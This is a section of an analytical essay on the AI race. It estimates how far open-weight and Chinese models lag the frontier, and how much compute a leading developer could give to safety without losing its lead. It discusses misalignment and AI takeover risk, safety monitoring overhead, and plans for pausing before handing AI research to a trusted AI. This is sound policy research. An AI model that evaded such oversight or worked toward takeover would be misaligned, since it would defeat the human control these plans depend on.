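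### Open-weight and Chinese models

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now come mostly from China, so the lag of open models behind closed ones and the lag of Chinese models behind American ones largely overlap. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, on CAISI's evaluations, including CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

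| Published | Follower | Measured on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since January 2023 | ECI | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | 6 months | CAISI |
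| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The rise from three months to four on the ECI is weak evidence that the gap widened, because one average covers almost three years and the other only five months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

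The cyber figures, which measure skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, depend on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

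Both results showed a shorter lag for open models than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of AISI's newer range. The tests differ, but the leading models had also jumped ahead. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest gains in cyber skill it had seen. A backward-looking gap reflects such a jump late because it compares the follower with the leaders' older models.

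Some published gaps measure performance instead of time. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6 percent below American models in June 2026, compared with 9 percent below in May. A 6 percent gap is about six months if the best score rises 12 percent a year, or two months if it rises 36 percent a year.

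### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead was gone. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, cited in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months.

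Kimi K3's lag depends on the index used to measure it. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, but below Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, between the scores of OpenAI models from early February and early March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90 percent interval for that score was 153.9 to 158.2. The low end corresponds to a lag of roughly seven months and the high end to roughly three.

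scaling01 trusts the ECI more, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 was unusually good at some of this work. It ranked first in a test of code for web pages, according to The Decoder, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. The best American models solved close to 90 percent. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

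UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but it shows a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

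The projected gap was also longer. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that both would match Mythos Preview on the ECI in late December 2026, eight and a half to nine months after Anthropic announced the model. A trend line through all the leading Chinese models gave a gap of 11 months.

Later events can test these estimates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if Kimi K3 had cut the lag to six weeks, a Chinese model should have matched Astra by mid-October. Instead, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

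### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average, and also 8 ECI points behind. These figures seem to disagree, because 8 points is 6.9 months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

Most of the difference comes from the way Epoch AI handles uncertainty:

1. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available.
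2. It looks for the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better.
3. To decide what is significant, it draws many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculates every model's score for each sample.
4. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, it counts as having caught up.

An open model can therefore count as matching a frontier model that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

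The last month or so of the difference arises because a new frontier model widens the gap in points immediately but doesn't change the date when the frontier passed the follower's score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, by Epoch AI's estimates that May. The frontier had passed that score five months earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best model on 20 April scored 157.7, so Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind, or 5.3 months at 14 points a year. Three days later, OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4. The gap in points grew to the equivalent of 6.6 months, but the gap in dates was still five months.

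Four months is roughly the shortest lag consistent with the test results. Six months is the best estimate of how long ago the leaders were at the open models' current level. Seven months is how long open models would need to reach today's frontier if they advanced at the frontier's pace. The seven-month figure is closest to what a leader needs to know, but a leader that is more worried about losing its place than about doing too little safety work should plan on four months.

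### The leading developers

The leading developers have hardly any lead over each other to cover an alignment tax with. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026, and they are the top two models on the ECI, with roughly tied scores (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). One developer could still have a small lead, because the usual margin of error for new models corresponds to 2.6 months.

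Two months earlier, which model led depended on the subject. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, or 1.7 months at the usual pace. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The pattern may have continued in November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of valuable professional work but called it bad at software engineering. If coding ability matters most for speeding up AI research, Anthropic may have had a lead that the overall score didn't show.

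Anthropic or OpenAI, acting alone, therefore can't count on the four to eight months that separate American from Chinese models. If one of them spent four months on safety, the other would take first place. The leading American developers could use that lead without changing places among themselves only if they all accepted similar taxes.

### Unreleased models and private tests

Published leads compare release dates, but companies have models before they release them. The lead in development is the lead in release dates, plus the time the leader holds its model before release, minus the time the follower holds its own. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for three and a half months before a model of its class was generally available to customers. If a Chinese rival released its models one month after finishing them, a four-month lead in release dates would mean a development lead of six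 and a half months. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month to the true gap.

Epoch AI gives another reason its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which were private. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to suit the result.

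The effect varies between comparisons. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a public software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, and on PortBench, a private one in which models rewrite programs in other languages. In log-odds, GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 was nearly five times as large on the private test as on the public one, while its gap to Claude Opus 4.8 was about the same on both.

### Copying and theft

Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training on millions of exchanges with American models. It is unclear how much this shortened their lag. scaling01 notes that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers have gained on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Copying could explain their faster gains, but so could training for the kinds of tasks in the index, luck, or the fact that following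 is generally easier than leading.

A company's lead over rivals that copy its models depends partly on its own choices. If it keeps its best model private, rivals can't copy that model, so its forward-looking gap should grow. Ahmed lists a crackdown on such copying among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with export controls and the state of China's own chips.

A rival could end a developer's lead at once by stealing its model's parameters, though the rival would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to build the next one. Averaging over this risk can mislead. If a developer has an eight-month lead and there is a one in four chance that a rival steals its model, the average lead is six months, but the developer will have either eight months or none. A safety plan that needs six months would fail if the theft happened.

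### The largest share a lead covers

A tax uses up a lead when the delay it causes is as long as the lead. Setting the delay in the earlier formula, d = −ln(1 − s)/g, equal to a lead of L years and solving for s gives the largest safety share that the lead covers:

s = 1 − e^(−gL)

For a lead of four months, L is 1/3 of a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, gL is 0.50 and e^(−0.50) is 0.61, so the developer can give up to 39 percent of its compute to safety without falling behind its rival.

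| Lead | Largest share, compute-only growth | Equivalent overhead | Largest share, modest algorithmic progress | Equivalent overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 12% | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| 4 months | 39% | 65% | 58% | 138% |
| 8 months | 63% | 173% | 82% | 467% |

The compute-only columns apply to a tax on all research compute, and the others apply to a tax on training runs alone. Doubling the lead less than doubles the share covered, because each extra month covers a fraction of the remaining compute. If research compute grows only threefold a year, an eight-month lead covers 52 percent instead of 63 percent.

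Faster progress has the opposite effect on a tax on training compute. Mowshowitz writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier models were, but "the months are denser now". If effective compute grew at twice the modest rate, a four-month lead would cover a tax of 82 percent of training compute, the same as an eight-month lead covers in the table.

The lead has to cover all the developer's taxes combined. If safety testing delays each release by a month but doesn't hold up the next model, a four-month lead leaves three months, enough to cover a 31 percent tax on compute.

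A rival's own safety work extends what the lead covers. If the rival gives a share r to safety, the limit becomes:

s = 1 − (1 − r) × e^(−gL)

If a developer has a four-month lead and its rival gives 5 percent of its budget to safety, the developer can give up to 42 percent without falling behind. With no lead, it can match its rival's safety share but not exceed it. Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers easily covers its 6 percent safety share, which delays it by at most 15 days. But Anthropic is nearly tied with OpenAI, so it may fall behind if OpenAI gives a smaller share of a similar budget to safety.

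An error in the estimated lead matters more than an error in the estimated growth of compute. For a four-month lead, changing compute growth from fourfold to fivefold a year raises the largest tax the lead can cover only from 37 to 42 percent. But the lead over Kimi K3 covers a tax of 17 percent if it was 1.5 months, as measured on the Artificial Analysis index, and 49 percent if it was 5.3 months, as measured on the ECI.

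A developer that overestimates its lead should find out from its rival's next few models. Suppose it thinks it has a four-month lead and starts giving 39 percent of its research compute to safety. In the modest setting, about 2.3 months of the delay should appear at once and the rest over two or three years. If the rival has caught up by the time the developer releases its next model, either the lead was shorter than it seemed or the tax causes more delay than the formula predicts.

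### Paying with extra compute

A developer with more compute than its rival can pay a tax without falling behind. If it has K times as much and gives a share s to safety, it has K × (1 − s) left for every unit its rival has. The two are level when that equals 1, so the largest share is:

s = 1 − 1/K

A developer with 25 percent more compute than a rival can give 20 percent of its compute to safety and still have as much left as the rival has in total. One with twice as much can give half, and one with ten times as much can give 90 percent.

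This share can't simply be added to what a lead covers, because the lead often comes from extra compute. If two developers have equally good methods, having K times the compute for long enough produces a lead of ln K / g years, and both formulas give the same share. For example, twice the compute produces a lead of 5.5 months at compute-only growth, and both formulas give 50 percent. A developer can count its compute separately only if the advantage has not yet shown up in its models, perhaps because it has just opened a large data centre.

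The formula also assumes that both developers use compute equally efficiently. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. With equal methods, OpenAI could devote 91 percent of its compute to safety and still match Moonshot. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that would explain a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency over that time. The remaining factor of nearly 7 could come from copying, better engineering or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI calls speculative.

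If a rival gets E times as much capability from each unit of compute, the largest share of compute a developer can give to safety falls to 1 − E/K. With K at 11.4 and E at 6.8, OpenAI could give about 40 percent instead of 91 percent. A developer should therefore compare how much compute each side needed to reach the same score before relying on its extra compute.

An advantage in compute can also shrink. Suppose a developer starts with twice its rival's compute and grows it 4.5-fold a year, while the rival's grows sixfold. At the start, the developer can give 50 percent of its compute to safety and still match the rival with the rest. After one year it has 1.5 times the rival's compute and can give 33 percent. After two years it can give 11 percent. Estimates of a rival's compute may also be too low. According to Axios, Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive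 smuggling networks, and official sales figures would not include those chips.

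## How much of a lead a careful developer could spend

How much of its lead a developer can spend on safety depends on the size of the tax, when the developer incurs it and whether its rivals do too. Writers on AI policy have reached very different answers, and we can use the conversions to test several of them.

### Do safety rules cost days or months?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, argues that the safety rules under discussion in the United States are too cheap to affect the race. The rules would make the largest AI companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander estimates the cost in four steps:

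1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on the same work.
2. Alexander guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent.
3. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent.
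4. Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.

Alexander puts America's advantage in compute over China at tenfold and equates that with a lead of one to two years. A 2 percent overhead reduces the advantage to about 9.8-fold. A 1 percent overhead uses up 1.6 days of the lead if a tenfold advantage is worth one year, and a 2 percent overhead uses up 6.3 days if it is worth two. Calculating the delay from compute growth of 4.5-fold a year gives a similar range, 2.4 to 4.8 days.

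The training cost in step 2 is probably too high for a single run. If OpenAI put half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 into research, and a tenth of that half into final training runs, those runs cost about $2.5 billion. Spending $25 million on testing would add 1 percent to the cost of the final runs but only 0.1 percent to the cost of research compute. Alexander's percentages therefore still hold if they refer to all research compute, which is the more useful base for calculating a delay.

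The lead in Alexander's essay is longer than the four to eight months that evaluators have measured, but six days is only 5 percent of even a four-month lead.

Alexander also considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low. A 10 percent overhead would use up 15 to 30 days of lead at the essay's conversion rate. Ten such rules, each adding 10 percent, compounded, would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up 5 to 10 months. Alexander accepts that delays of this size could tip a close race, but points out that decisions about chip exports matter more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the US government let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips, America's advantage would fall to about twofold. That drop from tenfold would take 8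 to 17 months off the lead at Alexander's rate, although the full loss would appear only after several years of such sales. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, argues that tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

### Friction inside companies

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), the blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but not with the conclusion. Krishnan argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else, because staff have to coordinate with the people doing it, and this slows each round of experiments. For example, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. The post doesn't try to measure the slowdown, and Krishnan acknowledges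 that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify it.

Alexander replied under Krishnan's post that the 1 percent already includes friction, because it is ten times the direct cost of testing, so adding more for friction would count it twice. Krishnan answered that friction limits a company's speed, which is different from an extra cost.

An extra cost causes a lag that levels off, but if progress is slower, the lag keeps growing. The table is based on the assumption that compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

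| Size of the effect | Lag if it is an extra cost | Lag after one year if it slows progress | Lag after three years if it slows progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days | 11 days |
| 2% | 5 days | 7 days | 22 days |
| 10% | 23 days | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 25% | 1.8 months | 3.0 months | 9.0 months |

If the alignment tax is 1 or 2 percent, the disagreement hardly matters. To use up a four-month lead, safety rules would have to add 65 percent to costs, or slow progress by 11 percent for three years. For an eight-month lead, the figures are 173 percent and 22 percent.

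A slowdown of 11 percent is about 110 times the direct cost of testing, so it would happen only if Alexander's multiplier of ten were far too low. It could be, because friction need not be proportional to direct cost. Suppose a company runs experiments in 30-day rounds, and a new rule makes researchers wait four days for approval before each round. The approval might cost almost nothing, but each round would take 34 days, and progress would slow by 12 percent. The conclusion would therefore change if safety rules added about four days of waiting to every month of research.

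None of the rules on Alexander's list requires approval before an experiment, so the estimate of a few days seems about right for them. Krishnan's objection would apply to stricter rules, which Krishnan expects to come with time, as they did for banks after 2008 and airlines after 2001. A company could detect such delays by timing its rounds of experiments before and after a rule takes effect. The gap between American and Chinese models would be a poor measure, because a slowdown of 11 percent would shorten it by only 1.3 months a year, which is less than the usual error in measuring it.

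Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and Alexander thinks better security would keep American models out of Chinese hands. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, lowering the chance of theft by 2.6 percentage points would save 6.3 days on average, enough to offset the highest estimate of the delay the rules cause. Krishnan doubts the rules would help this much, since companies already guard models worth billions of dollars and Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them.

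### Why 10 percent can be too much and tenfold acceptable

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but accepts a tenfold or hundredfold tax on AI systems that do alignment research. The claims are compatible because the two taxes affect the developer differently.

In the market, customers compare products side by side. If prices for a given performance fall 13-fold a year, a model that costs 10 percent more per answer is only two weeks behind. But that lag persists, so customers can always buy a cheaper model that performs as well. Leike notes that developers who build on these models can switch between them very easily. A short delay can therefore lose many customers in the long run.

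An AI system doing alignment research inside a company has no customers to lose, so the total cost of the research is what matters. In Leike's example, a 1,000 percent tax raises that cost from 1 to 11 percent of the budget, and the delay grows from two days to 25 if all of the cost is compute. A 10,000 percent tax would make the research cost as much as the rest of development and cause a delay of 5.6 months, which a four-month lead would not cover. A tax that high is bearable only if the untaxed research costs much less, say 0.1 percent of the budget, or if a single discovery would solve the problem for good.

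The same reasoning applies in the market if few tasks need expensive safeguards. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using costly, specialised agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are fewer than 1 percent of the total. A tax of 1,000 percent on 0.1 percent of the computing work adds an average overhead of 1 percent. The same tax on 1 percent of the work adds 10 percent, the level that worries Leike. The proposal also depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance.

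The 10 percent limit is a judgement, and developers sometimes exceed it. OpenAI accepts an overhead of about 20 percent for safety monitoring, perhaps because the percentage applies to only part of its compute, or because few rivals offer an equally good model.

In a short Alignment Forum post, Vivek Hebbar thinks that competition is the main difficulty if a safe system takes between 1 percent more compute and 100 times as much. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that is a delay of two days to three years. If safety takes between 100 and 10^25 times as much compute, a delay of three to 38 years, Hebbar would say that nobody has solved alignment, and no realistic lead would help.

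### Plans for spending a lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) starts from how much time people could secure for safety and asks what they could do with it. The last column of the table converts that time into the largest share of compute a developer could permanently give to safety, assuming compute is the only thing growing.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety work | Largest permanent safety share |
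|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Not limited by rivals, if all take part |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 78 to 99% |
| C | A leading company, by spending its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 22 to 68% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Whatever compute the company allows |

Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort and there is no time to spend. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI systems taking over is 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the difference between them doesn't measure the value of ten years, because the plans also differ in how hard people try. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

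Plan C requires a company that is ahead of all its rivals, but the leading American companies are almost level. Plan D would cause little delay by comparison. If the small team got 3 percent of research compute, the delay would be a week.

The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project shared with Axios for *First look* (2026), works out Plan C in more detail. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of them. The company continues at full speed until its AI can automate both AI research and technical safety work. It then pauses capability research, spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy, and hands the management of AI development over to it. The company keeps part of the lead in reserve because the AI will also need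 time to proceed safely while competitors catch up. The roadmap carries a disclaimer that it is a very rough draft.

### The argument for pausing late

Saving safety work for the end doesn't give it any more compute. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and its compute grows 4.5-fold a year. It could give safety 53 percent of its compute throughout that growth, or nothing until the last six months and then everything. Safety gets the same total either way, because capability research ends up with the total compute it would have reached six months earlier without the tax.

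Compute can do more for safety research later, because later AI systems are more useful research assistants and researchers can study the more dangerous systems directly instead of guessing how they will behave. In one estimate in the roadmap, the speed-up in safety research is the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. On that estimate, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast if AI triples the speed of research labour, and 5.1 times as fast if AI makes research labour 15 times as fast.

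Suppose the developer keeps one month of its six-month lead in reserve and pauses for five. An early pause, at the threefold speed-up, would produce as much safety research as about 10 months of unassisted work, while a late pause, at the 15-fold speed-up, would produce about 25 months' worth. Waiting would be better even if the lead shrank to four months, since a three-month pause would still produce 15 months' worth. If the lead fell below about three months, pausing early would have been better.

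The speed-up at the planned starting point is very uncertain. One of the roadmap's authors gives an 80 percent range of 5 to 100 times for research labour. With the same exponent, each month of the pause would equal 2.6 to 16 months of unassisted safety research. The upper figure is probably too high, because the roadmap predicts that safety research will fall further behind as AI gets more capable. Safety work is harder to check than capability work, and people need time to understand the results.

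### The case for pausing earlier

The roadmap gives three situations in which a developer might slow down sooner:

- **The developer may lose control before the planned pause.** If its safeguards would stop working on AI that capable, continuing to that point is dangerous. The roadmap would still accept some of this risk to save time for later.
- **The lead is large.** A company with 12 months could spend three early and still have nine for the later pause. The roadmap considers this unlikely under Plan C.
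- **Security is poor.** If Chinese progress comes mainly from leaked American models and methods, slowing down in America also slows China, so an early slowdown costs almost none of the lead.

The last case depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Suppose the leader stops for three months. If the follower does all its own research, it makes three months of its usual progress. If it gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader and that part stops too, it makes only 0.6 months. Most copying takes time, so the follower would probably still have some of the leader's earlier work to absorb, and the leader would lose between 0.6 and three months of its lead.

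Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* also calculates when a leader should begin its own pause. In the model, a period of fast development starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If that period would take 18 months at full speed, the best time to pause is at the very start. If it would take 36 months, the best time is 14.8 months in. A late pause is therefore not always best, although AI can already do much of the research by the start of this period. The baseline in Gan's companion paper on racing assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge early as late. If the result about pauses depends on the same assumption, it leaves out the roadmap's main reason to wait.

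Some safety work also can't be compressed into a few months. *Safety tax functions* points out that people may need time to learn how to use a technology or to think a problem through. Extra research assistants would not help much with either, so a developer should begin such work before the pause.

A developer should keep a larger reserve if it is less sure of the size of its lead. The ECI's usual margin of error is 2.6 months, so a developer that measures its lead at four months and wants to be fairly sure of staying ahead can spend only about 1.4 months, and less once it sets aside time for the work after the pause.

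### How much would a leader choose to spend?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which several teams compete to build powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will avoid a disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest score wins, and choosing more safety lowers a team's score. *Enmity*, written e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

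Suppose a team's score is its ability minus its safety level, everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To win, the follower has to choose a level just below s − D.
2. If the follower does this, its expected benefit is about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected benefit is (1 − e) × s.
3. The follower therefore gives up as long as s − D is no greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is no greater than D/e.
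4. The leader chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If enmity is 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. If enmity is 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the follower would rather lose to a safe leader than win with a much more dangerous AI. A lead of 0.2 then gives a safety level of 0.4. If the top two teams are tied, neither takes precautions unless enmity is zero. Extra teams make things worse by shrinking the average lead. If abilities are spread evenly at random over a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

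Real companies don't fit the extreme case. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, yet both use compute for safety. Some safety work improves the product, and a company may care about a disaster for reasons the model leaves out. But the model explains why hostility between rivals matters as well as the size of the lead. The same four-month lead allows more safety work against a rival that fears an accident than against one that fears only defeat.

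Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that every developer chooses how to divide its spending between safety and performance. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that a developer far ahead can spend more on safety. But a small lead can be worse than no lead, according to their summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, because the follower may cut its own safety spending to catch up. A leader that uses up nearly all its lead could therefore tempt its rival to take more risks just when the two are close, which is another reason to keep a reserve.

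In the model, if developers are alike and more capable AI needs a growing share of spending to keep it safe, cheaper compute makes everyone less safe. If extra spending improves safety more than performance, cheaper compute makes everyone safer. Subsidizing a careful developer's compute can backfire, since its competitor may respond by taking more risk. The summary suggests making subsidies conditional on conduct, such as passing a safety audit.

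In the main example of Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three evenly matched companies each have a one in three chance of winning a commercial prize. Falling one month behind lowers a company's chance to 31.7 percent, and falling four months behind lowers it to 27 percent. The company bears the whole loss from its delay, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk, so it accepts another month only if that month lowers the total hazard of catastrophe by at least 8.3 percentage points. A rule that slowed all three companies equally would be worth accepting for a reduction of 0.25 points. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, so the gap between 8.3 and 0.25 illustrates the mechanism but is not a measurement of real companies.

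All these models treat the amount of safety work as a choice, but the amount required may change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* describes the required tax as a curve with a peak, and argues that the peak's height matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. If safety takes 60 percent of research compute permanently, the delay is 7.3 months. If it takes 60 percent for only three months and capability research slows in proportion, the delay is 1.8 months. A four-month lead would therefore cover the short peak but not the permanent tax. This supports saving the lead until the peak, if the developer can recognise it in time. A sudden jump in capability could give the developer almost no warning.

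### When rivals pay the same tax

If every developer bears the same alignment tax, none of them loses any relative lead. When two developers each give up 20 percent of their compute, the ratio of their remaining compute stays the same. Each reaches any given capability 1.8 months later, so the gap between them in months doesn't change either.

The next table shows what happens to a four-month American lead over China when different groups of developers give 20 percent of their compute to safety.

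| Who gives 20% | Careful developer's lag behind an equal American rival | Its lead over a Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| One American developer | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |
| All American developers | None | 2.2 months |
| All developers in both countries | None | 4.0 months |

This works only if companies spend equal shares of their research budgets. A fixed cost is harder on smaller companies. Tests that cost $25 million would take 0.1 percent of a $25 billion research budget but 10 percent of a $250 million one, and the smaller company would fall behind by nearly another month.

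An equal safety share also doesn't guarantee slower development. In Gan's model, when every company must give 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies offset part of the extra safety by going faster. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

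Agreements between competitors to slow down also carry a legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

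*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes a much larger joint tax, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains that both countries would put nearly all their AI chips in data centres the other could inspect. They would set a limit on AI capability and raise it together at the same rate. No developer could bear such a delay alone. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a ten-year delay is equivalent to a developer giving up all but one part in 3.4 million of its compute.

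The agreement would also have to last. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties between America and Russia lasted for decades. Each side might also hide chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate of more than a decade depends on the hidden stock staying small. If it grew as fast as the monitored stock, the secret project would be less than three years behind, according to the formula.

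Even if neither side cheats, a joint pause gets riskier with time if chips keep accumulating. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader. If both sides kept to it for 24 months first, the rival would need only about 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute to restart with.
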